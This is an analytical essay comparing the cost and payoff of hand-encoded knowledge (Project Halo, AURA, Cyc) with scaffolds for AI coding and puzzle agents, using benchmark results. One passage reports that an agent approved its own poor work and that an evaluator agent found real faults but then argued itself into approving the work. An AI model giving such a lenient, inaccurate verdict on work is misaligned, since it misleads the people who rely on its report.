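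Ontoprise's results show how much knowing the questions can raise a score. Its engineers first encoded the textbook without looking at the 50 sample questions that Vulcan had released, and the system could handle about 30% of them. They refined it until it could handle about 70%, but it scored 44% on the real exam.

SRI's system lost some marks because knowledge engineers, rather than chemists, encoded the textbook. They wrote that only positive ions can be Lewis acids (chemicals that accept a pair of electrons), which any chemist would have known was false. They also assumed that questions about ionic equations always concern chemicals in solution, but one exam question involved a chemical heated to 300°C. R1's experts could spot such mistakes on a diagram, but an SRI engineer's misreading of the textbook could go unnoticed until a question depended on it.

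The system could not realistically save as much time by answering questions as it took to build. If a chemist needs six minutes to answer a question, a system that is right 49% of the time saves at most about three minutes per question on average. It would have to answer about 95,000 questions to make up for the 28 person-months spent building it, even if asking the questions and checking the answers took no time.

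The building work averaged seven full-time people. If all seven spent the two weeks translating questions, each question took more than five and a half hours. At anything like that rate, *r* in the break-even formula is far larger than *h*, and no number of questions is enough to break even. It would be unfair to call this a failed product, because Vulcan wanted to measure a technology and had deliberately left English out of the pilot. But anyone who wanted to use the system would have had to encode every new question as well.

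### A hundred times more knowledge

Cycorp brought far more existing knowledge to the pilot than its rivals did. Its system started from the 6,000 concepts in the free version of Cyc, and its engineers added 8,000 more from the full version and 1,000 new ones for chemistry. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others. Ontoprise started from nothing and wrote 345 logical statements for answering questions and 138 rules for explaining the answers.

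The extra knowledge gave Cycorp's system no measurable advantage. It came last overall and took over 12 hours to run the exam, compared with two hours for Ontoprise's system and five for SRI's. Some of its explanations were more than 16 pages long, because the program could put every step into English but was poor at filtering out the trivial ones.

Cycorp's program lost some marks because of how it handled multiple-choice questions, which had little to do with the size of its knowledge base. When it couldn't prove one choice right, it tried to prove the others wrong, and sometimes it returned several letters, for which the graders gave no credit. It did slightly better than the other programs on the detailed questions, where this didn't matter. But the free-form section included questions that needed a little common sense, and there SRI's much smaller system clearly won. Cyc may have contained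 the right knowledge and Cycorp's engineers couldn't get the program to use it in four months, but the result would have been the same for a buyer.

### Scientists enter the knowledge themselves

Letting scientists encode their own subjects seemed to be a remedy for both the cost and the engineers' ignorance of chemistry, because nobody would have to explain chemistry to a programmer. The team at UT Austin compared this with the arrival of Fortran, an early programming language that let scientists write their own programs without knowing how the machine worked.

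From 2004, Vulcan paid for AURA, a system built on this idea. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works. A biologist highlights a paragraph of the textbook, and the software suggests concepts that might match its words. The biologist then draws a diagram in which, for example, a line labelled "has part" connects a cell to a ribosome, and AURA turns the diagram into logic. Knowledge engineers had already built a library of general concepts such as "attach" and "move".

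People no longer needed an engineer to enter their questions, but they still had to rewrite them. A physics problem about a car that speeds up from 12 to 25 metres per second became five short sentences in a restricted form of English, and a multiple-choice question became a separate question for each choice. People learned to do this in four hours, but often needed several attempts to reword a question. They also knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked.

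In the main evaluation, in 2008 and 2009, one experienced scientist per subject encoded part of a textbook. These scientists had worked with AURA's developers for months. Their results on questions they had used for testing were much better than on questions they had never seen:

| Subject | Pages | Known questions correct | Unseen questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 70% or more | 47% |
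| Chemistry | 67 | 73% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 70% or more | 36% |

The physics figure of 36% comes from a chart, but the text of the same article gives a figure above 40%. Gunning and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in chemistry partly to "overtuning", meaning that the chemist had fitted the knowledge base to the known questions and covered the rest of the syllabus badly. AURA also had no way to enter a procedure, such as the steps for balancing an equation. The knowledge engineers in the pilot had scored between 37% and 49% on much the same chemistry. The new method therefore seems to have done worse in the one subject that allows a comparison.

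The evaluation also included newcomers, mostly graduate students, who got 20 hours of training and about 120 hours to enter knowledge. Gunning and colleagues tested their work on 50 unseen questions per subject, chosen to suit AURA's abilities, so the scores are higher than they would be on a full exam. One biology student's knowledge base answered 21% of the questions after 120 hours and 60% after 300. Twenty hours of training was not enough for the student to match an experienced user, who reached 60% in 120 hours and 76% after about 600.

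Three biologists in India, trained by local knowledge engineers, got the best result. They worked as a team and spent about as many hours in total as the three biology students. Their knowledge base answered 75% of all the unseen questions, compared with 47% for the experienced scientist at SRI. Gunning and colleagues treat this comparison cautiously because the working conditions differed. If each biologist spent 120 hours, as each student did, the team needed about eight hours a page, compared with 67 in the pilot.

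This may have brought the price down to $100 a page, a figure that comes from Mark Greaves, Vulcan's director of knowledge systems, in an interview for Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*. Greaves spoke of a hundredfold fall in cost "with an increase in performance", and cited a 2006 test in which AURA answered about 40% of questions across the three subjects.

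The hours from the later evaluation allow a rough check of the $100 figure. At that rate, the 44 pages of biology should cost $4,400. That would pay the student about $37 an hour for the first 120 hours, which is reasonable, but by then the knowledge base answered only 21% of a favourable set of questions correctly. Reaching 60% took 300 hours, which lowers the pay to just under $15 an hour. The team in India would have earned about $12 an hour each, which may have been enough there. So $100 a page is believable for typing in the knowledge, if the typist's wages are low. It leaves out the training and the years that SRI, Boeing and the university spent building AURA and its library. Those costs make sense only if people encode a great many pages.

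In *What Is Hard About Representing Biology Textbook Knowledge?*, Chaudhri, Goldenkranz and colleagues (2011) describe their attempt to expand the encoded part of the biology book from 50 pages to 300 using a "knowledge factory," in which an expert took each sentence in turn and represented it as well as possible. Nearly a decade after the pilot, experts still had to decide what it meant to represent a sentence and which basic concepts to use for it.

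### Cyc's forty years

Cyc was a far larger attempt at the same kind of work. The AI researcher Doug Lenat, who started it in 1984, thought that AI programs failed outside their narrow fields because they lacked the knowledge everybody has. Lenat (1995) gives examples in *CYC*, an article on the project's first decade: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. No textbook or encyclopedia states such things, so Lenat's staff wrote them down by hand, in logic.

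Lenat expected the handwork to end. Once Cyc knew enough, it would be able to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. Lenat's 1986 estimate of what this would take can be set beside what happened:

| | Person-years | Rules or assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 1986 | 1,000, probably 2,000 | 250,000, probably 500,000 |
| Actual by 1995 | about 100 | about 1 million |
| Actual by 2017 | about 2,000 | about 24 million |

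The forecast of the labour was remarkably good, but the forecast of the number of rules was far too low, even allowing for differences in how people counted them. By 1995 the staff had written at least twice as many rules as Lenat thought necessary, with a tenth or less of the labour, and Cyc was still far from finished.

Yuxi Liu, who went through Cyc's archives, puts the project's total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting "never came" (quoted in Tsai 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). On those figures, an assertion cost about $7. But much of Cyc's promised value depended on having enough assertions, and nobody knew how many that was, so the low price of each one was little help in estimating the cost of finishing. R1's builders also underestimated how many rules they needed, but R1 was useful with 750.

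### Would reuse have paid for it?

The best argument for spending so much on general knowledge is that many projects can share it. *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing*, a 1991 article, argues that builders of expert systems kept paying to encode the same things from scratch, and that the cost of this duplication would become prohibitive as systems grew. With a shared base, each new project would pay only for its own specialized knowledge, such as R1's rules, which were almost useless outside Digital.

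The argument is sound if the general base saves later projects more in total than it cost to build. If Cyc cost $200 million and halved the cost of a $700,000 project like one of the Halo teams', it would take about 570 such projects to recover the investment. That is a lot of projects, but not an absurd number over 40 years.

The savings in Halo were much smaller than half. Barker and colleagues estimate that 10–20% of SRI's chemistry knowledge came from the team's existing library of general concepts, mainly ones such as units of measurement. If Cyc had saved 10–20% of each project's cost, it would have needed about 1,400 to 2,900 projects to break even. In Halo, it produced no measurable savings for Cycorp. By the end of the pilot, Cycorp had also not managed to merge the new chemistry back into Cyc, so the next project couldn't easily build on it.

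Reusing knowledge also takes work. In the late 1990s the US Defense Department ran a programme to build large knowledge bases quickly, starting from about 3,000 of Cyc's most general terms. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues found in *Does prior knowledge facilitate the development of knowledge-based systems?* that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others. *Using Prior Knowledge*, a case study from the same period, lists the steps that reuse took: translating the old knowledge into the new system's language, understanding it, cutting out the relevant part, reformulating it, and merging it with the rest. Someone has to do all of this before reuse saves any encoding time, and understanding another person's logic can be slow.

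Cyc's commercial work gives the defenders some support. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc already contained the fact that people who sit together know each other. A program with only financial knowledge might have missed the connection. Cyc's staff could reuse this common sense for each customer, but they still had to interview experts and go through company documents, which is the expensive part of building an expert system.

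Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), many of them veterans of Halo or Cyc, point out in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the full Cyc knowledge base was proprietary and that the free version contained only a small fraction of it. Defenders can therefore argue that reuse was never tested fairly. Restricted access does explain why few outsiders built on Cyc, but it doesn't explain Halo's results, because Cycorp's own engineers had the full knowledge base. The chemistry exam may have been a poor test of common sense, but the pilot did test whether the shared base made specialized knowledge cheaper to add, as it was supposed to.

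In 1995 Lenat wrote that the question of how far users could get with something simpler than Cyc would "be settled empirically". Chaudhri and colleagues don't consider it conclusively settled, but they acknowledge great progress on many of the jobs Lenat had in mind for Cyc, including machine translation, grammar correction and understanding speech. They credit much of it to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs (databases of facts about people, places and organisations). Language models got very far on these jobs with a simpler method, learning an enormous amount of general knowledge from text without anyone writing it out in logic.

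Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and sympathetic critic, accepted in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that nobody would use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for a language model, but argued that machines must still learn to represent and reason about common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues now propose a more modest project than Cyc. They want open modules of knowledge that people can check and engineers can install as easily as a software library. They suggest measuring success partly by whether people other than the creators adopt the modules. Their better examples are tasks like calculating income tax, where the rules are already written down and a wrong answer is costly. A tax module could earn back its cost from tax returns alone, without hundreds of other projects sharing it.

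## Coding agents: what a better model does to an elaborate scaffold

A scaffold built around a language model can leave out much of what Cyc's staff wrote by hand. It still has to make up for what the model can't yet do alone, which changes every few months. This is easiest to see in programming, because engineers have tried dozens of scaffolds on the same problems with one model after another, and a computer can grade the results.

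### A hundred lines of code against a full workbench

The best-known test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real Python projects. An agent gets the report and a copy of the project, and has to find the fault and edit the code. Hidden tests then check whether the edit works, so this is a scored task, meaning that a program can grade it reliably without human help.

mini-SWE-agent is close to the smallest scaffold that can attempt these problems. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding agents, and this one takes roughly 100 lines of Python. On each turn of its loop, the model gets the full record so far and replies with a single command. There is one prompt template, plus a limit on steps and a limit on cost.

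OpenHands has far more features than mini-SWE-agent. It gives the model a file editor, a web browser and an interactive Python session, keeps a permanent log of every event, and can carry out several actions at once. Yet Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's published scores are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size.

Other scaffolds restrict the model more than they equip it. Agentless has the model locate the fault, write a repair and check the repair, in that fixed order. This helped when models were weaker. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Agentless solved 38.8% of the problems, while SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, solved 23.2%. Both figures come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that collects results for many pairings of model and scaffold.

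### Do the scores converge?

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the survey's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a difference of 100 problems. With Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% and OpenHands 77.6%, a difference of four problems. The smaller gap doesn't prove that a good enough model makes the scaffold irrelevant.

The 20-point spread is probably inflated, though. The 33.6% result is from June 2024, while the other results that specify a version use a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024. Without the June result, the spread is under five points. The two spreads also cover different sets of scaffolds, because mini-SWE-agent has no score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

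It is fairer to follow mini-SWE-agent across models and compare it each time with the best of the richer open-source scaffolds:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best richer scaffold | Gap in points | Gap as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 3% |

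The last column shows the share of failures that the richer scaffold prevented, as a test for a ceiling effect. Scores bunch together near the maximum because a better scaffold has fewer failures left to prevent. If that were the only effect, the gap in points would shrink while the share stayed about the same, which is what happened between the first two models. With Opus 4.5 the share itself fell sharply, which a ceiling at 100% can't explain.

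But the Opus 4.5 row depends heavily on how much the model could reason before acting. It scored 76.8% when it could reason at length and 74.4% with a medium allowance. OpenHands beats the medium score by 3.2 points, or about an eighth of that run's failures. Guo and colleagues warn that their table mixes such settings and isn't a controlled experiment. The benefit of a rich scaffold on these problems does seem to have fallen, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

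For a while, a good scaffold also raised scores more than a new model did. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports 74.6% for its elaborate scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4, against 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent with the newer Sonnet 4.5. But by mid-2026, mini-SWE-agent had reached 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.6% with GPT-5.5, both higher than the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in its proprietary scaffold.

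SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Both flaws could make different scaffolds score alike, because a model that remembers a fix doesn't need help finding the bug, and no scaffold can pass a test that rejects the right answer.

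### Comparisons from 2026

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) tests three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored above 95%, which leaves hardly any room for scaffolds to differ, so their small gaps are weak evidence of the same convergence. Kimi K3 failed 4.0% of tasks in its worst scaffold and 2.3% in its best, a ratio of 1.7. For Inkling the ratio was 1.9. By this measure, the scaffold mattered nearly as much for Kimi K3 as for Inkling, although Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap on 642 tasks is small enough that it could be chance.

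Harder tasks avoid the ceiling, but their results disagree. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), agents upgrade software from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 31.3% of the tasks in one scaffold and 32.2% in OpenHands, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10 points. This supports the idea that strong models don't need much scaffolding. But in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), the newer Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 29.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one.

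The differences are larger still on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent must get a computer into a specified state by typing commands. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds each and found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffold. Opus 4.6, whose score hardly changed between scaffolds in RoadmapBench, ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, which uses automated search to improve a scaffold. The model's sensitivity to scaffolds evidently depends on the tasks and on which scaffolds are compared.

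These are entries on a public leaderboard, so the gaps probably overstate what an ordinary user would gain. A model with more entries will tend to have a wider range of scores. Builders can also tune a scaffold to known tasks, which may not help on new ones, as later happened with puzzle games. Better models also brought large gains with the same scaffold. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, GPT-5 scored 49.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2%.

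METR, which measures what AI agents can do, rates an agent by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) cites METR's results with a minimal scaffold, which were about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and twelve hours for Opus 4.6. Model improvement alone therefore accounts for about a twelvefold increase.

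METR still treats scaffolds as important, however. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning them for two of its models and less on the rest, and it regards its published figures as lower bounds. For someone with a particular job to do, two to three weeks would be a long time to spend on a scaffold for a single model.

Some of the remaining differences come from how developers train models. *DCAS* (2026) tested small open models with extra training in programming. One model's score fell from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Before the extra training, the models' scores varied less between scaffolds, so the training seems to have tied them to particular tools and formats. A poor score in a minimal scaffold may therefore reflect the model's unfamiliarity with the scaffold, even if the scaffold has everything the task requires.

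A more elaborate scaffold can also get better results by doing more work. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better in their developers' own scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent, but also made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls there. In the break-even formula, such a scaffold raises both *p*, the success rate, and *r*, the cost of each run.

### Problems solved in one scaffold and missed in another

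Two scaffolds with the same score may still solve different problems. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all with GPT-4o, on 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the same benchmark. The best scaffold solved 147. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 problems were solved by all five. GPT-4o could therefore solve 37 problems that it missed with the best scaffold. Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds designed by people limit performance, and they propose having an AI improve the scaffolds instead.

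Luck could explain much of the 37-problem gap that Hao and colleagues attribute to the scaffold. They give no repeat runs for the comparison, and the same agent often solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next. Suppose a single scaffold always solves 110 of the problems and solves another 74 half the time, for an average of 147 per run. Over five runs it would solve about 182 different problems, while its best run would solve about 152. Luck alone would produce that gap of about 30.

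Luck can't explain the rest of the data as easily. In the invented case, all five runs would have solved about 112 of the same problems, more than twice the real figure. The runs would also have similar scores, whereas the four weaker scaffolds solved only 102 to 119 problems each. Scaffolds clearly affected what GPT-4o could solve, but the count of 37 is not a good measure of how much a better scaffold would add.

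In *SWE-Nexus*, making four attempts in the same scaffold, Claude Code, raised the average share of hard tasks solved from 7.4% to 10.2%, an increase of 38%. By comparison, adding four more scaffolds to the best one raised Hao and colleagues' total by 25%. The tasks and models differ, but trying again can apparently help as much as trying another scaffold.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds a similar pattern with newer models on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. With Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4, every task was solvable in at least one of the scaffolds tried. The scaffold also affected how the agent worked. Opus 4.5's rate of reading information from images was 3% in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent.

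To get these gains, a user would have to know in advance which scaffold suits each task, or run several and pick the right answer. Picking is easy when there are reliable tests. Without them, the user has to check several answers instead of one, and the extra successes might not justify the extra checking.

### General questions and the price of a run

The most direct challenge to the idea that better models need less scaffolding comes from outside programming. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, and published the predictions before collecting data. The first scaffold was a standard loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a plan before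 carrying it out.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's stronger models were more sensitive to the scaffold, the opposite of what Starace predicted. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of them, gained the most from the structured scaffolds, with a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scores. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differed across scaffolds by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones, so model family seemed to matter more than strength.

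The 28-point gap leaves out many of Opus 4.7's runs in the structured scaffolds because a software fault had spoiled them. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The standard loop also had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from that of the tools. Starace turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, which may have favoured scaffolds that told them to plan. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that the value of scaffolds declines steadily.

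Scaffolds that do the same job can also differ enormously in cost. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds on a fixed task on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The agent had to find a reported problem, create a separate branch of the code, apply a ready-made correction, save it, submit it for review, and count the files in a folder. A small model with 27 billion parameters completed the task in all seven scaffolds. It read 17,416 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, in a scaffold called Tau and 2,418,828, or 139 times as many, in Codex.

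That comparison changes both the scaffold and the way the agent reaches GitHub. Tau had only the command line. Codex also had the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents lists of tools, and sent descriptions of all 44 GitHub tools with every request. Among the model's completed runs that used only the command line, the scaffold that used the most tokens used about 18 times as many as Tau. That gap is very unlikely to be luck, because repeated runs of an identical setup typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and at most by 5.4. But the test covers one simple task, and most results come from a single run.

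In the command-line runs, the median cost was about 1 cent in pi, the cheapest scaffold, and 73 cents in Claude Code, at list prices and with somewhat different models. Either scaffold would easily save money over a person paid $20 an hour if it did the job, since 73 cents buys just over two minutes of that person's time. But a company that runs the task 100,000 times a year would pay about $72,000 more for Claude Code than for pi, though much of the general-purpose machinery is unnecessary for a task this well defined.

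### A scaffold for building whole applications

An elaborate scaffold has little to add when the task is a small repair. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, wanted an agent to build a complete application from a sentence or two, and found that a plain agent tended to lose track of the task or approve its own poor work. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a scaffold that divided the work among three agents, all running on the same model.

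The planner turned the short request into a full description of the product. It left out most technical details, since a mistake there would spread through everything built afterwards. The builder then worked in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on the criteria for finished work. The sprint on one part of the first application had 27 criteria. The evaluator clicked through the running program in a browser as a user would. If the work fell below a fixed standard on any measure, the builder got a list of faults and tried again.

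The first test was a program for making simple video games, with Opus 4.5 as the model:

| Setup | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Full scaffold | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full scaffold produced a program with more features and playable games, though a wall in one level was too high to jump. It cost $191 more. At $100 an hour, that would pay a programmer for less than two hours, which may or may not be enough to repair the cheaper version. The scaffold's advantage is therefore plausible for this job but not overwhelming, and the evidence is only one run of each.

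The table also leaves out the work of building the scaffold. At first the evaluator was a poor tester. It would find real faults, then produce reasons to approve the work anyway. Several times, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions. R1's builders had done much the same with the mistakes in its diagrams.

Then the model improved. Rajasekaran held that every part of a scaffold reflects an assumption about what the model can't do, so each part needs retesting when a new model arrives. The first attempt to simplify the scaffold removed a lot at once, which made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered. After that, Rajasekaran removed one part at a time.

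The scaffold for Opus 4.5 already lacked the context resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed. The scaffold for Opus 4.6 also dropped the sprints, because the model could work coherently for over two hours without dividing up the job. The evaluator now ran at the end of a build instead of at the end of each sprint. The planner stayed, because without it the builder started work at once and produced an application with fewer features.

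The simplified scaffold built a music-production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. Both the application and the model had changed, so the $75 difference in cost doesn't show how much simplifying saved. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, also say the costs aren't a matched comparison. Rajasekaran gives no result for Opus 4.6 building the music program alone, so the benefit of the remaining scaffold is uncertain.

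The evaluator accounted for 43% of the total cost. Its three rounds of testing cost only $10.39, but the two rounds of rebuilding that followed its reports cost $42.77. It caught serious omissions, such as a record button that recorded nothing. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably by itself. A better model handles more tasks alone, but an evaluator can still be worth paying for on harder ones.

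Removing parts is also upkeep. At $125 to $200 a run, five trials with one part missing would cost $625 to $1,000, not counting repeat runs to rule out luck. Someone also has to try out the resulting applications. A team that builds only a few applications might reasonably leave an obsolete part in place.

### The bitter lesson and the useful life of a scaffold

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the general form of this argument in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but in the long run general methods that could use more computing power did better. Search and learning won in chess and Go, and statistical methods, then neural networks, won in speech recognition. Sutton thought the lesson was bitter because building in human knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the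 researcher, but progress eventually stalls.

Cyc fits this description well, and so do the sprints in Anthropic's scaffold. But the lesson concerns the long run, and a scaffold only has to repay its cost before a better model replaces it. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. R1's rules, for example, paid for themselves even though researchers learned little about general intelligence from them.

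A scaffold often has little time to break even, though. *SWE Atlas* covers Anthropic's Opus models from version 4.1 in August 2025 to 4.7 in April 2026, with 4.5 and 4.6 in between. That is three replacements in eight months, or about one every eleven or twelve weeks. The invented scaffold from the first section needed 10 tasks to break even against a person and as many as 27 against a plain agent. If the next model makes it worthless, one task a week is just enough to break even against a person. Breaking even against a plain agent could take more than two a week, starting on the day the current model comes out.

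Time spent building a scaffold also shortens its useful life. Rajasekaran worked for several months on the application scaffold and a related one for web design, and Opus 4.6 came out while the simplification was under way. Someone who doesn't need the result immediately can instead wait to see whether the problem goes away with the next model, but in the meantime the work goes undone or somebody does it by hand.

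Rajasekaran doesn't expect scaffolds to disappear. A stronger model makes some parts unnecessary but also makes harder jobs possible, and those jobs need new parts. While removing the sprints, Rajasekaran added instructions on how to build an AI assistant into each application, because the techniques were too recent for the model to know much about them. This is a good reason to expect people to keep building scaffolds, but any particular one may not last, and a team that keeps taking on harder jobs will keep paying to build them.

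### Parts that a better model doesn't replace

Sutton's argument applies to the parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weakness. Other parts supply something that no amount of intelligence would provide, such as access to a database, a fact that only the company knows, or a test of whether the work is right. These parts go out of date too, but for other reasons:

| Part | What it does | What makes it obsolete |
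|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Stop the model from finishing too early | A model without that habit |
| Sprints | Keep a long job coherent | A model that stays coherent alone |
| Browser control | Lets the evaluator use the application | A change in the software |
| A shop's refund rules | Supply private facts | A change in the shop's policy |
| Acceptance tests | Show whether the work is right | A change in what the customer wants |
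| Spending limits | Cap the damage from a mistake | A change in how much the owner will risk |

R1 contained both kinds of knowledge. A modern model might work out for itself when to start placing circuit boards, but it would still need Digital's database of parts, which kept becoming incomplete as new products came out.

Much of a large coding scaffold is of this second kind. Barbaste and colleagues found that large scaffolds differ from mini-SWE-agent mostly in permissions, crash recovery, cost control, and ways for users to add their own tools, none of which a benchmark score captures well. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* likewise gives security, cost and user experience as reasons for a scaffold to set limits. By mid-2026, OpenHands could run Claude Code or Codex inside itself, so users could replace the agent and keep the surrounding system.

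The division isn't always clear-cut. The evaluator's browser gives it access to the application, while its instructions to be strict compensate for a model that is too lenient. A better model might still need the browser but not the instructions. A scaffold can also provide access in a form that a good model doesn't need. In the GitHub task, the agents needed a way to reach the site, but those with only a command line managed without descriptions of 44 tools because the models could already use the ordinary commands.

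Anthropic built its hosted service for agents around this distinction. The loop that calls the model is replaceable, while the log of each session and the connections to outside systems sit behind interfaces meant to outlast it. The code that the agent writes and runs can't reach passwords or access keys. The engineers had considered giving the agent keys with narrow permissions, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited key. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, so the part of the scaffold that keeps keys out of reach becomes more necessary.

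## Puzzle games: a scaffold that worked on one game and failed on another

People who build scaffolds for coding benchmarks usually know what kind of problems to expect, and often the exact problems, so a high score may partly reflect tuning. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026, is a fairer test because most of the games are secret. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet that makes tests of general intelligence.

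### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. On later levels, the player has to combine what they learned on earlier ones. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards. In another, g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan each run so that the ghosts hold switches open.

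The foundation tried out each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Their moves also set the standard for scoring, which the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out:

level score = (moves a person needed / moves the AI needed)²

The person in the formula is roughly the median player among those who finished the level. An AI that takes 100 moves where that person took 10 scores 1%. Taking fewer moves than the person earns at most a small bonus. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, so an agent that finishes only the first level of a six-level game gets less than 5%.

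Only moves in the game count against an agent's score. The agent can reason, run programs and search its records for any length of time without losing points, so a scaffold that helps it think between moves can raise the score a lot.

### Built on three games, tested on the rest

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds using only three of the 25 public games: ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University focused on memory. Each picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the record of a long game soon exceeds what a model can take in at once. The team's scaffold let the model run Python code over that record to retrieve what it needed, such as every move that changed the score. With this scaffold, the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people take.

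The foundation then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers could not see beforehand. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold.

The foundation concluded that models could read the boards and send moves, because a good strategy was enough to solve TR87. It also concluded that specially engineered scaffolds were a poor way to measure progress toward general intelligence, because their performance on games the builders had seen did not carry over to games they hadn't seen. The official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

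TR87 and BP35 don't support the second conclusion. The Duke team had seen neither game, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar. The test therefore produced one very large success and one failure on unseen tasks. Two games out of 22 are also weak evidence for any general claim. Duke's tools for searching a file and running code contain nothing specific to a particular game.

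BP35 was probably just a harder game. Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at the company SingularityNET, built several agents whose prompts and files contained no rules or solutions for any game. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gives their scores on both games, with a range for each model because the agents and the amount of reasoning varied:

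| Model | TR87 | BP35 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47–100% | 0–25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50–100% | 2–67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100% | 32–100% |

GPT-5.4 could already do well on TR87 but made almost no progress on BP35, which became solvable as models improved. Some of that improvement may come from training data that included the games, because anyone could already play them when OpenAI brought out the two newer models. Even so, a general scaffold can fail because a game is too hard for the model, so the failure is weak evidence that the scaffold doesn't suit the game.

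The Duke team later published a more developed version of its scaffold in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4% with it on all 25 public games. Even if Opus had scored 100% on the three games used to develop the original scaffold, it would have averaged about 35% on the other 22. The team had had access to all the games by then, so this isn't a clean test on unseen tasks, but a scaffold that worked only on the games it was built for would be unlikely to produce this result.

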